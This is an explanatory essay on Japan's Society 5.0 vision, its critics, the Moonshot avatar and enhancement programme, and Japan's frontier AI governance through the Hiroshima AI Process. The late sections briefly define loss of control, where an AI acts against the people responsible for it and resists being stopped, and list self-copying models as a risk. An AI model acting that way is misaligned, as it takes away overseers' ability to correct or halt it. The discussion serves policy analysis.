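# Japan's Society 5.0 as an alternative to the AGI race and to transhumanism

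## 2016 to 2021: what Society 5.0 proposes and who promotes it

Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's vision of a human-centred society that joins cyberspace and physical space to grow the economy and solve social problems. Does it give a country a goal other than building machines that surpass people or redesigning people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any person. The AGI race is the competition among companies and states to build either of them first. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. A government could stay out of the AGI race and still pay for brain implants, so Society 5.0 could be an alternative to the race without being an alternative to transhumanism.

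### Five stages and a definition

Every five years the Japanese government adopts a Basic Plan for science and technology, which a Cabinet Office council known as CSTI drafts. Society 5.0 first appeared in the fifth of these plans, which the Cabinet approved on 22 January 2016. In the Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0*, an explanatory web page, officials define it as a "human-centered society" that makes economic development compatible with solving social problems, through a system that closely integrates cyberspace (the digital world of data and models) with physical space. The number marks its place in a historical series. H-UTokyo Lab's *Society 5.0* (2020), a book by a joint laboratory of the manufacturer Hitachi and the University of Tokyo, contains a fuller version of that series:

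| Stage | Society | Way of producing | Transport | Ideal of the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Hunter-gatherer | Capturing and gathering | Foot | Viability |
| 2.0 | Agrarian | Manufacture | Ox and horse | Defensiveness |
| 3.0 | Industrial | Mechanisation | Car, boat, plane | Functionality |
| 4.0 | Information | Information technology | "Multimobility" | Profitability |
| 5.0 | Super smart | Merging cyberspace and physical space | Autonomous driving | Humanity |

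The right-hand column is closer to advertising than to history. Every past city gets a practical purpose, and only the future one gets humanity.

The human-centred wording also seems to have come a little later. It does not appear in the chapter on Society 5.0 in the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), at least in the English translation, and the Hitachi–Tokyo book quotes it from a 2017 government strategy. The 2015 report describes a "super smart society" that provides each person with the right products and services, in the right amount, when they need them, whatever their age, sex, region or language. People in this society would live alongside robots and AI, but the report lists AI only fourth among seven basic technologies, as a support for connected devices, data analysis and communications.

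The council wanted Japan to build the world's first super smart society, and it compared the effort with Germany's Industrie 4.0, the United States' Advanced Manufacturing Partnership and Made in China 2025. It picked 11 systems to develop first, with transport, energy and manufacturing at the core. The plan was therefore part of an international race from the start, but a race for industrial leadership rather than for a superhuman machine.

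### How the loop works, and who steers it

Society 5.0 relies on what engineers call cyber-physical systems, in which sensors collect data, software analyses it, and the result changes something in the physical world. H-UTokyo Lab gives the example of an air conditioner that measures the room's temperature, compares the reading with the temperature somebody has chosen, and starts or stops blowing air. A better air conditioner also has a model of the room that includes its size, its insulation and the positions of the people in it. When the real temperature differs from the one the model predicted, the air conditioner corrects the model.

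Power grids and railways have worked this way for years. The laboratory wants to extend the approach by linking the separate loops for energy, transport, medicine, shopping and education, so that planners can see how one affects another. For example, planners in a city with bad traffic may conclude that it needs a subway, when people drive because they feel unsafe on foot or because the roads flood. The outputs would steer machines and also "directly shape our actions and behavior", according to the book.

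Keidanren's *Society 5.0* (2018), a report by Japan's main federation of large companies, includes the case of older people who can no longer drive and who live where no public transport runs. With a few invented details, that case shows the whole loop:

1. Phones, travel cards and vehicles report where people are and where they want to go. The local clinic shares its appointment times.
2. AI builds a digital model of the town's journeys: who needs a lift, at what hour, and how long each road takes in snow.
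3. The software tries out alternatives inside the model, such as two vans or three, a fixed timetable or pick-up on request, or different clinic hours.
4. Self-driving vans carry out the plan that scores best.
5. Sensors record how long people really waited, the AI adjusts its model, and the cycle begins again.

AI is used in every step after the first, but somebody has to decide what "scores best" means. Short waits for patients, low costs for the town and few empty runs conflict with one another, and no amount of data can rank them. H-UTokyo Lab illustrates its answer with traffic lights, where drivers want green, pedestrians want to cross and residents want less exhaust. People consult one another to define the best state of the traffic, and AI then finds the signal pattern that produces it. The lab wants as many of the people affected as possible to take part in the consultation, especially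 residents.

This division of labour, in which people set the ends and machines supply the means, is the closest the early literature comes to a rule about control over AI. The rule has a gap, because the same chapter predicts that data will be turned into information and then into knowledge without human intervention, giving people better access to the resulting knowledge. If software has diagnosed the problem and drawn up the options, the town's residents are choosing only among the options it gives them. The chapter recognises part of this danger. It warns that people may drift into following AI recommendations about what to buy and use, and proposes teaching them to handle data. It cites Barcelona, where residents put pollution sensors on their balconies and used the readings to campaign for better environmental policy.

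### The troubles the plan answers

Japan had domestic reasons to want such a system. H-UTokyo Lab cites a forecast that the working-age population would fall by nearly a third, from 76 million in 2015 to 52 million in 2050. Fewer workers pay less tax, while pensions, care and the upkeep of ageing bridges cost more, and some people of working age leave their jobs to look after their parents. Young people have moved to the cities as factories went abroad, yet shops and transport firms there still cannot find staff. Keidanren also cites low growth and strained public finances. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation worried that Japan's research papers were slipping in the international rankings and that the government had been missing its own research spending targets since the second Basic Plan.

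The list has hardly changed. In MEXT (2024), the education and science ministry still names ageing, low birth rates, rural depopulation and economic disparities as the problems that robots and automated driving are meant to overcome. Self-driving buses are more welcome in a country short of bus drivers than in one worried about drivers losing their jobs, which probably explains much of the optimism in these documents. The council also hoped that Japan could profit from its problems by exporting complete systems once they had worked at home.

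The sixth Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved on 26 March 2021, kept the concept but changed the emphasis. The Cabinet Office now described Society 5.0 as a sustainable and safe society that is resilient against threats and unpredictable events, and in which individuals can realise "diverse well-being". Officials also stated more explicitly that every element of society was to have a digital twin, a working copy in software that planners would redesign before applying the changes to the original. To keep engineers from doing this alone, the plan called for "convergence knowledge", which combines the humanities and social sciences with the natural sciences. Digital Watch's *The Sixth Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* reports about 30 trillion yen of government research spending over five years, within a public and private total of 120 trillion. Officials placed other programmes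 under the same vision, including Moonshot, which funds research towards goals mostly set for 2050.

Well-being is the important addition because it is harder to provide than physical goods. In 2011, a Cabinet Office commission had already divided it into socioeconomic conditions, health, and relatedness, meaning a person's ties to family and community. Sensors can provide a good deal of information about the first two. H-UTokyo Lab concedes that little is known about how Society 5.0 would affect human relationships, including whether people would spend their free time with friends or with AI friends.

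### What business promised and what it wanted

The best-known defences of Society 5.0 come from the institutions that helped to write it. Large companies welcomed the idea, and Keidanren credits it to the private-sector members of the government's council. Hiroaki Nakanishi, then chairman of Hitachi, and Makoto Gonokami, then president of the University of Tokyo, both sat on that council and helped to draft the plan, as they recall in a conversation that H-UTokyo Lab reprints.

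Keidanren's 2018 report, subtitled "Co-creating the future", is the most enthusiastic of them. The federation found "super smart" too narrow and proposed an "Imagination Society", where people combine digital technology with imagination to solve problems and create value. It promised liberation from the fixation on efficiency, the suppression of individuality, disparity, anxiety, and the limits of resources and environment. It used the slogan "Society 5.0 for SDGs" to link the proposal to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, but admitted that Society 5.0 would not be enough by itself to meet them.

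Keidanren describes AI as the "distribution and commoditization of abilities". Driving skill used to belong to individual drivers, but once a system drives far better than most of them, anyone can use that skill. If the same happens in diagnosis, translation and design, a small firm or a person in a mountain village can do what once took a large organisation. Keidanren borrows the phrase "Internet of Abilities" for a network in which human and machine abilities can be combined and shared. It is therefore proposing to augment people, though with technology that stays outside the body.

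The promise about disparity is the weakest. Keidanren says it will keep wealth and information from concentrating in a few hands, but the English edition names no tax, competition rule or form of ownership that would do so.

Keidanren makes more concrete demands in a companion summary, also titled *Society 5.0*. It asks the government to digitise its own work, move money and powers from the centre to local authorities, propose international rules for sharing data safely, and leave more room in research funding for unexpected results. It wants AI, mathematics, informatics and life science to be compulsory for all students. It asks companies to give startups more support and existing industries less protection, set up separate units to develop new ideas, and change the Japanese custom of lifetime employment and promotion by seniority.

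Keidanren's members could benefit commercially from Society 5.0. Keidanren calls Japan's difficulties a "treasure-chest" for problem solving, since other countries will age too and may buy the solutions. It also argues that the spread of connected devices favours Japanese firms, whose strength is in physical machinery. H-UTokyo Lab writes more frankly about the competition. It says Society 5.0 arose as companies that gather data in bulk were winning in the data-driven economy, leaving firms in smaller countries such as Japan and Germany looking for a foothold. It also expects new business from pooled data and calls for lighter regulation to allow it. These commercial interests don't make the social aims insincere, but some of the proposed changes, such as looser employment customs, would suit many employers whether or not Society 5.0 arrives.

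### The case for a people-centric society

The Hitachi–Tokyo book has a better argument than any of this, and it again starts with the air conditioner, which keeps people comfortable but warms the planet. Governments usually treat such conflicts as a choice between living frugally and letting the problem grow. The book argues that technology should be judged by how far it lets a society avoid that choice, so that it can cut its emissions or care for its old people without making everyone's life worse. It divides each social target into structural transformation, technological innovation and quality of life. The third part is meant to stop planners from meeting a target at the residents' expense.

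This leaves open what a good life is once machines do most of the work, which the sixth chapter discusses under the heading "human co-becoming". It argues that industrial capitalism valued people for their labour, and that the capitalism that followed valued them as consumers of information and experiences. If AI relieves people of both roles, they might live in comfort, or they might be bored, with nothing meaningful to do. More possessions would not solve this, since owning a self-driving car does not give anyone a purpose. According to the chapter, what remains valuable is people's own transformation, which nobody can achieve alone because a person becomes human through others.

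The authors draw on Japanese Buddhism. The thirteenth-century Zen master Dōgen taught that the self must contract to make room for others. The ninth-century monk Kūkai wanted to know the world from within, as a potter rather than a geologist knows clay. But the authors' test is practical and comes from the economist Amartya Sen's idea of capability, a person's actual ability to do the things he or she values. A stack of DVDs would please someone who watches television at home all day and speaks to nobody, but bicycle lessons would do more, because they would help that person get out and meet people.

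This standard is demanding. A machine servant that works flawlessly but leaves its owner alone fails it. Some of Society 5.0's showpieces may fail it too. The van that takes an old woman to the clinic passes because she meets people on the way, but the telemedicine appointment that saves her the journey may not.

The argument is an odd alternative to AGI, though, because the authors take for granted a future technology that "far exceeds human abilities" and ask how people should live with it. They give no reason to avoid building it. The argument is also closer to transhumanism than it looks, because the authors complain that older visions of the future left out the possibility that human beings might be fundamentally transformed. They want that transformation to come through practice and the company of others, whereas a transhumanist would look to technology. They admit that co-becoming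 has no fixed end and could go badly.

The book also accepts that Society 5.0, like any society, must regulate behaviour, but it warns against relying on rewards and punishments. People who are paid to save energy may stop wanting to save it for its own sake, and those who are pressured to save it may waste it when nobody is watching. The book prefers gentle nudges, though it admits to having no clear answer about who has the right to nudge.

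One passage in the book itself calls Society 5.0 "a catchphrase with little in the way of concrete details". Nakanishi presents this openness as deliberate, arguing that nobody should dictate from the outset what the new society will look like. That is a fair way to begin a conversation, but without concrete details it is hard to tell whether the vision has failed.

### AI as a service

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, directly contrasted Society 5.0 with AGI in a 2026 article for Asia Times. He argues that Western debate focuses on whether the machine will become conscious, surpass human intelligence or escape control, while Society 5.0 starts from the system around the machine. Information circulates from sensors to software and back to people and institutions, and he locates the intelligence in this circulation. He describes AI as a service inside the loop, writing that "AI may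 optimize the means, but it does not determine the ends."

Krikke supports this with two pieces of early policy. In a 2017 speech, the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, spoke of AI drawing "new wisdom" from data, and gave medical records, factory maintenance and automated driving as examples. The government organised its AI technology strategy around productivity, health and mobility, with no plan for a single general-purpose intelligence. From this Krikke concludes that no single AI needs to become generally intelligent, because the capability is spread across many specialised parts.

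He describes the early documents well, but they may not amount to a reason against AGI, because nothing in the architecture rules it out. A single general model that could schedule the vans, read the scans and balance the power grid would fit into the same loop, and the engineers who run the loop might well prefer it to a dozen narrow systems.

Krikke is also the only one of these writers to make the comparison, and he does not mention transhumanism. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation compared Society 5.0 with foreign industrial programmes. It came closest to discussing AGI or transhumanism when it remarked that robots, AI, regenerative medicine and neuroscience will affect "human existence itself", and that society must therefore rethink its relation to technology. Keidanren compared Society 5.0 with the American platform companies and with German and Chinese industrial policy.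 H-UTokyo Lab, in its chapters on definition, philosophy and outlook, compared it with Industrie 4.0 and present-day capitalism. The idea that Society 5.0 is an alternative to AGI or to transhumanism is thus other people's interpretation of these texts. All of the texts predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the fact that they do not mention AGI is weak evidence that the writers considered and rejected it.

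The European Commission's Industry 5.0, set out in a policy brief in January 2021, is narrower than Society 5.0 because it concerns only industry, while Society 5.0 also covers homes, hospitals and whole cities. The Commission focuses on workers, and says manufacturers should fit technology to the people on the factory floor and treat their skills and well-being as an investment. The Japanese texts focus more often on residents, patients and users of services, and mention workers mainly because their number is shrinking. Neither the Commission's brief nor Japan's Basic Plan binds companies. The brief is advice, whereas the Basic Plan rests on a 1995 law and a Cabinet decision and guides the research programmes of Japan's ministries. Society 5.0 therefore has more official weight, though citizens have no right to enforce it.

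## From 2019: is the vision human-centred, and does it reject transhumanism?

The Japanese government set out what it meant by "human-centred" in March 2019, in the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. The drafters began with three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and added seven principles:

1. Human-centricity: AI must not infringe fundamental rights, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
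2. Education and literacy: everyone can learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
3. Privacy: people have a substantial say in how others use their data.
4. Security: society studies the risks and does not depend on one type of AI or a few.
5. Fair competition: no dominant country or company collects data unfairly.
6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: people can find out when AI is in use and where its data came from.
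7. Innovation: the government removes rules that stand in the way, and researchers share data and computers across borders.

"We should not build a society where humans are overly dependent on AI," the drafters wrote under the heading of dignity. They also did not want AI used to control behaviour in an excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience. This is in tension with the Hitachi–Tokyo book of the following year, in which the data loop was expected to shape what people do.

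The drafters were a council of 25, chaired by Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. His deputy, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratory and led a Keidanren task force on AI principles. Eleven members held posts at companies, including Hitachi, Toyota and NEC. Most of the others were academics or heads of research institutes, and the council included no trade unionists.

The council also wanted Japan to become an "AI-Ready Society", which it defined as "a society adapted to the use of AI". People would still choose what AI is for, but schools, workplaces and government would have to change before the country could benefit fully.

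### Ethics as reassurance

James Wright (2023) objects to that order of priorities in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*. He read official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviewed three members of the committees that drafted Japan's AI principles. He found that AI ethics served three purposes, and that restraining people or organisations was not among them.

The oldest use of ethics is known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Engineers build something, and ethicists then remove whatever might stop the public from accepting it. Officials also used ethics as a "(geo)political tool", hoping to lead the writing of international rules ahead of China and South Korea, and to show a domestic audience that Japan was leading. The third use borrows from science fiction and treats ethical problems as belonging to future superintelligent machines, so that nobody has to deal with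 the problems that exist now.

Wright calls the result "deeply conservative", and his best example comes from the start of the effort. In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence put a robot maid on the cover of its journal, a young woman with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. After a public outcry, the researcher Arisa Ema persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism. The Social Principles describe a future of cooperation that transcends gender, but Ema, who later sat on the council that wrote them, reported that women made up 13.8 per cent of the drafters.

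The interviews show why the wording is so mild. On an earlier committee, some computer scientists argued that people would not be able to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that people must control it. The members settled on abstract, non-binding language that both sides could accept. The council behind the Social Principles debated a ban on military AI, in keeping with Article Nine of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Most members hesitated, and the council dropped the idea so that other countries could agree to the principles.

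The drafters' best reply is that their mild approach worked. All three interviewees said that Japan's drafts had influenced the OECD's AI principles of May 2019. The G20 countries modelled their own principles on the OECD's a month later. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents the Social Principles to businesses as the way to put Society 5.0 into practice. The economy ministry has argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, so government should set goals and hold companies accountable for reaching them.

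However, success abroad is weak evidence of what employers do in Osaka. Wright's evidence, on the other hand, concerns texts and committees. It shows that the principles had no means of enforcement, which is a serious flaw, but not that AI has made Japanese inequality worse.

### Weavers, inventors and comfortable lives

Critics can now look for the effects on residents in Woven City, which Toyota opened in Shizuoka prefecture in September 2025. According to Spremberg, in *Japan's "Super Smart" Society 5.0 and Toyota's Woven City*, the town has two classes of people. "Inventors", mainly Toyota engineers and scientists, develop products and services. "Weavers" try them out while Toyota collects their data.

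Felix Spremberg, of Ghent University, compares this with Taylorism, the early twentieth-century style of management in which engineers planned the work and operators carried it out. Woven City's data mainly help Toyota develop products for the world market, above all vehicles, whereas other company-run smart cities use their data to help run the city. Spremberg finds almost nothing about citizenship in Toyota's publicity, although the company speaks of "co-creation", and concludes that the inhabitants live under "technocratic rule".

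A defender could answer that Woven City is a test site, never meant as a model of government, and that people who try out a car do not expect to vote on it. The defender could add that the Hitachi–Tokyo authors wanted residents to help decide what counts as a good result. Spremberg could test that second answer by finding out whether a weaver can refuse a sensor or propose an aim that Toyota does not share. So far he has made only a preliminary analysis of publicity material, which shows how Toyota presents the town, and interviews with weavers would reveal more.

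The philosopher Glenn McLaren thinks consultation would not help, because he sees the comfort that Society 5.0 promises as the danger. In *Why the Future Needs Ecological Civilization and Not Society 5.0* (2021), he starts from the premise that people develop intellectually and morally by overcoming obstacles. In Society 5.0, AI would anticipate and meet each person's needs, perhaps sending a pizza before they had consciously decided to order one. Without obstacles, people would stop developing and become as dependent as children, living in "one huge retirement village". McLaren likens this to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where pleasure and conditioning keep the population obedient. He adds that a system that needs constant data about everyone is a surveillance society, even if its owners call it something else.

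The Hitachi–Tokyo authors, whom McLaren quotes at length, have a good answer to him. They want to reduce accidents and illness because these make people dependent, and they want old people to be able to stay in their own homes. Few people grow morally from being unable to climb a staircase, and McLaren does not separate obstacles like this, which shut people out, from those that teach them something. He also made up the pizza example himself.

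His argument is stronger when he quotes the authors' hope that forecasts of people's feelings will help them "adopt more pleasant behaviors". Here the software would influence the choice itself. The Social Principles discourage this but give residents no way to stop it.

### Is it vague, and is it nationalist?

Several critics complain of vagueness. McLaren cites Jack Moss, who said in 2019 that official statements lacked detail on how an open data system would obtain data owned by private companies. Spremberg calls Society 5.0 a vision rather than a coherent set of technology policies. Wright finds few definitions in the AI principles.

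The Social Principles partly agree. They decline to define AI, remark that loose definitions have helped research, and apply to "highly complex information systems in general". A loose definition is sensible for a technology that changes every year, but less so for "human-centred", whose meaning is supposed to stay fixed as the technology changes.

Some of the academic literature has the same problem. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) calls human-centricity "operationally vacuous". Of the 120 papers he reviewed, mostly about people and machines at work, 67 invoked it as a design principle, but none offered a way to measure it across a whole firm and relate it to productivity. He criticises workplace research, not Japan's policy papers, so he supports the critics only indirectly.

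He also proposes a definition. Suppose that AI multiplies what workers produce by a factor φ(D, W). D is the amount of AI a firm has installed, and W stands for five features of the workplace:

- how clearly the AI presents its advice;
- who has the authority to act on it;
- how people and machines divide the tasks;
- how each learns from the other;
- the psychological and social conditions of the job.

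A workplace is human-centric if improving any of the five raises the multiplier (∂φ/∂W > 0 for each). Espinal Maya expects a factory where machine operators see the AI's reasons and can overrule it to produce more than one with identical software where supervisors receive the AI's recommendations and pass down instructions. He offers a 36-item questionnaire to distinguish the two kinds of workplace.

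This can be measured, but only because "human-centred" has come to mean "productive". An employer who protects workers' dignity in ways that reduce output gets no credit for it. Espinal Maya also proves, within his model, that human-centric design maximises profit only when enough of the workforce has skills that AI can augment. Below that threshold, the firm has no financial reason to adopt such a design, and its workers are the ones who would most need a rule requiring it.

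A separate charge is techno-nationalism, or treating technology chiefly as a source of national power and prestige. Wright comes closest to making it when he calls AI ethics a "(geo)political tool", but he does not use the phrase to condemn the whole vision. *Data Free Flow with Trust* (2024), a study of Japan's digital trade policy based on interviews with officials, business leaders and legal scholars, gives the charge some support. It traces Society 5.0 to a wish for an alternative to both China's "surveillance state" and Silicon Valley's trade in personal data. Japan had few large technology platforms of its own and wanted national autonomy as well as growth.

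The same study also has evidence against the charge. The prime minister's office emphasised social problems, the economy ministry and Keidanren emphasised growth, and legal scholars emphasised privacy. The government backed growth but pursued it by working with Amazon and Google, while the legal scholars looked to European privacy law. Wright's interviewees describe AI principles assembled largely from foreign examples. Japan wanted prestige, then, but before the turn to national security in 2026 it was not trying to do without foreign companies or ideas.

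### Freedom from body, brain, space and time

It is easier to judge whether Society 5.0 rejects transhumanism from what the government funds. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* gives the first goal of the Moonshot programme as a society in which people are free from the limitations of body, brain, space and time by 2050, which is very close to a definition of transhumanism.

The means is the cybernetic avatar, a robot or digital double that a person operates from a distance. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which manages the research, extends the term to devices that users control with their brain signals and to tiny sensors or engineered cells inside the body. Its illustrations of life in 2050 go further. *Augmenting body, cognition and perception for a fulfilling life* includes artistic sense stored in cyberspace and "implanted into users' brains". In the illustrated guide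 *Moonshot Goal 1*, an artist makes a work by installing an expert's craftsmanship in their own brain.

This work was in line with the official vision. A working group whose proposal appears in JST's *Moonshot International Symposium* recommended avatars as a major pathway to Society 5.0, and called the economy that would go with them "Cyborg Avatar Capitalism". Some members of the council that warned against overdependence on AI also work on Goal 1. Kitano, the council's deputy chair, is a deputy director of Goal 1, and Ryota Kanai leads its main project on brain–machine interfaces.

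The official reply, in JST's *Moonshot Goal 1*, is that avatars let more people take part in society. Japan is short of workers, and many people who could contribute are old, disabled, raising children or caring for relatives. An avatar would let them work or see others without travelling. Enhancement would be for those who want it, and researchers are to take social norms into account.

In 2025 the government moved the targets some way towards that reply. The changes appear in CSTI's draft review, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（案）* (2025). The programme's director confirmed in Hagita (2026), *目標１「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」*, that the goal would continue on the new terms.

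| Target | Original wording | After the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Avatars, 2030 | One person runs more than 10 avatars on one task, as fast and accurately as one | Several people run 10 or more avatars or robots on several tasks |
| Enhancement, 2030 | Anyone who wishes can strengthen body, mind and senses for specific tasks | Deleted. New targets cover remote work, brain interfaces for disabled people, and treatments with few side effects |
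| Avatars, 2050 | Several people combine large numbers of avatars and robots for large, complex tasks | Unchanged |
| Enhancement, 2050 | Anyone who wishes can raise body, mind and senses to the "top level" | Unchanged |

The results so far also look more like remote work and medicine than like a new kind of human being. JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について* (2026) lists 94 trials in shops, schools, clinics and elsewhere. One person ran up to 20 avatars at once, twice the number in the original 2030 target, but the avatars were doing simple tasks, and the number alone does not show that speed and accuracy stayed the same. An avatar system ran for 12 hours a day through the 184 days of the 2025 Osaka Expo.

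At a Tokyo café, people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots. More than 100 people had this work by September 2025, some every day and others once a month. The medical research is at an earlier stage. A person with the paralysing disease ALS composed simple sentences and moved a robot arm by thought alone. Electrodes threaded through a pig's blood vessel still picked up clear brain signals after 49 days.

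JST's outside evaluators gave the programme their top rating. They also asked it to explain more clearly how it would raise productivity and how the in-body avatars would progress to use in humans.

The café is the defenders' best argument, because it gives people jobs and company without altering anyone's brain. Goal 1 is currently a programme of assistive technology, but the review kept its 2050 enhancement target, which is transhumanist. Leaving the choice to the individual does not set Japan apart, since most transhumanists also want enhancement to be voluntary.

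CSTI also saw a threat in the rapid advance of generative AI since the government set the goal, and in the progress of developers in the United States and China with humanoid robots that need no operator. The council now expects avatars and AI robots to complement each other. But if the robots become good enough, shops will have little reason to pay people to operate avatars, even though the goal was meant to help those people participate.

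### Robots as members of society

In *Who Will Be the Members of Society 5.0* (2019), Matthew Gladden had already asked how a society could become more human-centred by surrounding people with machines that learn and decide for themselves. He sorts its future members into six categories, human and non-human, including autonomous robots and people whose bodies or minds technology has altered. He argues that all six have counterparts in the past. Farming societies took in working animals, and households took in pets, without treating either as citizens. He expects robots to join society on similar terms for the foreseeable future.

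The comparison makes robots seem less strange, but it misses a difference in power, because a sheepdog does not draw up the options from which the village chooses. Gladden's more useful warning is that people will not all want or need the same implants and virtual worlds, and in the extreme case could split into groups that share little besides territory. That would be a poor result for a policy whose stated purpose is participation.

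Some writers think that Japan will easily accept such company. On the techno-animist view, the Japanese draw a less rigid line between people and machines because of the legacy of animism, the belief that objects, animals and places can have spirits. Supporters can point to the AI society's 2017 guidelines, which required AI itself to follow them "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". One of Wright's interviewees similarly traced the phrase "AI network society", which the communications ministry had used for people and AI systems linked together, to a Japanese way of thinking that does not separate subject from object.

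Another interviewee gave a more mundane explanation, that three ministries were fighting over who should be in charge of AI and the communications ministry put "network" in the phrase because it was responsible for networks. A third said that the Social Principles contained no specifically Japanese values. Wright also cites two scholars, Frumer and Gygi, who dispute the animist account. Such accounts rely on a stereotype usually called techno-orientalism, which pictures Asia as both futuristic and mysteriously foreign. Japanese people can apply this stereotype to themselves, and it is useful to anyone selling robots.

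Japanese institutions act as though they still need to win the public over. A member of the AI society's ethics committee hoped the guidelines would reassure people that researchers "are not mad scientists". Goal 1 researchers have held 30 public events on ethics and commissioned comics and stories about brain interfaces to find out what readers think.

They have also begun to compare countries. JST reports that avatars in Dubai increased sales to shoppers of various nationalities, and a café in Aarhus, Denmark, employed 13 disabled people as robot operators in 2025. JST and Dubai Future Labs jointly studied how people from different cultures accept avatars. Funders in Dubai and Japan also supported a large survey, *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (Aymerich-Franch, 2026), on using avatars to extend human abilities in six areas, including well-being and the exploration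 of identity.

These studies concern avatars, not AI in general, so they are a weak test of the animist claim. A proper test would be to ask people in many countries the same questions about AI, along with what they believe about spirits in objects. Even if the Japanese were more accepting of AI than others, the shortage of workers might explain this just as well as animism.

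## From 2023: how Japan has tried to govern the most capable AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, poses two dangers that the Moonshot programme's avatars mostly do not. The first is misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, where an AI acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it.

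Whether Japan neglects these dangers is best judged from its own documents, because Wright, Spremberg and McLaren criticize Society 5.0 for other reasons, and Wright even saw talk of superintelligence as a distraction. By late 2026 a government panel was also asking a version of this question.

### A code for the most advanced systems

Japan began with diplomacy, using its 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, to start the Hiroshima AI Process. That October the governments agreed on 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct. *Hiroshima AI Process*, an online archive from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists the two as companion texts. In a joint statement, G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the principles and the code and spoke of "keeping humankind at the center".

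The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", with no test score or amount of computing power to show which systems those are. Developers are to look out for these risks when they test a model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for people who do not work for a state;
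- the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses in computer systems;
- control of physical equipment and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy;
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values;
- a chain reaction that could harm a whole city or field of activity.

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear. The closest listed risk is self-copying, since a model that has copied itself to other computers is harder to switch off. The governments did not explain why they listed this risk or what developers should do if they see a model attempt it.

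Under the code, a company developing a new model would have its own staff and independent outsiders try to make the model misbehave at several points in its development, in a secure setting, and would fix the problems they found. It would guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against thieves and disloyal employees. It would publish the model's abilities, limits and test results, and where possible mark the model's output so that users could recognise it as AI-generated. After release, it would watch for misuse, perhaps paying outsiders who report flaws, and share what it learned about incidents with other developers and the authorities. The code's other actions concern risk-management policies, safety research, technical standards, training data, and the use of AI against problems such as climate change and disease.

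A company that does none of this faces no penalty. The governments called some ways of developing AI "not acceptable", including those that pose substantial risks to safety, but they set no capability level at which a developer must stop and appointed nobody to judge whether a developer has reached it. They offered the code as interim guidance to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

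The scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa regard the wider framework, which G7 ministers endorsed in December 2023, as the first policy package for human-centred AI that the leaders of these democracies agreed on. The agreement was an early achievement for Japanese diplomacy. The code calls for "human-centricity" and supports the Sustainable Development Goals, as Keidanren had done in 2018, but it does not mention Society 5.0.

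### What companies disclose

The G7 had promised tools to help hold companies to the code. The main one is the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of questions about how an organisation finds and manages risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched it on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that pledged to answer the questions. Seven are Japanese, among them NTT, NEC and Rakuten, and the others include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

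The OECD announced reports from 19 organisations in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. It later counted 20 in the first round, ranging from multinational technology companies to small advisory and educational bodies. It found that many of these organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their models, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

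Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found that the reports varied widely in form, partly because the reporting tool had so little structure, and that organisations often cited European Union legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This is a problem for supporters of voluntary rules, since it suggests that some of the good practice in the reports may owe more to binding EU law than to the code. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, were more favourable. They found that documenting safety practices was useful to the companies as well as to outsiders, and they pointed to the framework's flexibility.

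Flexibility lets a small institute and OpenAI answer the same questions, but makes their answers hard to compare. The OECD launched a revised version on 2 June 2026 and invited organisations to update their reports every year. Reports submitted by 1 September will feed into its next review. The OECD also warns that taking part does not count as complying with any other set of rules. The reports contain only what companies say they do, and checking those claims would require somebody with access to the model.

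### Should the rules be voluntary?

The Japanese government had its own reasons for preferring guidance. In 2025 the AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, its AI strategy council and study group on AI rules, observed that many Japanese people were anxious about AI and that Japan was developing and using less of it than other countries. The group therefore wanted rules that would reassure the public without discouraging companies, and proposed combining existing laws with guidelines based on the Hiroshima process. This is reasonable for most uses of AI. A hospital that uses AI must still obey medical law, and a swindler who uses it still commits fraud. Fixed rules may also fall behind the technology, as the economy ministry had argued, and the large American developers joined a voluntary code without a treaty.

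The companies disagree about whether this is enough. On 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group questioned six of them about the rules they wanted, and four of their submissions are public. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a Japanese news report, Google warned against a rigid approach to frontier AI and duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted any incident-reporting requirement limited to cases such as those that had actually done serious damage in Japan.

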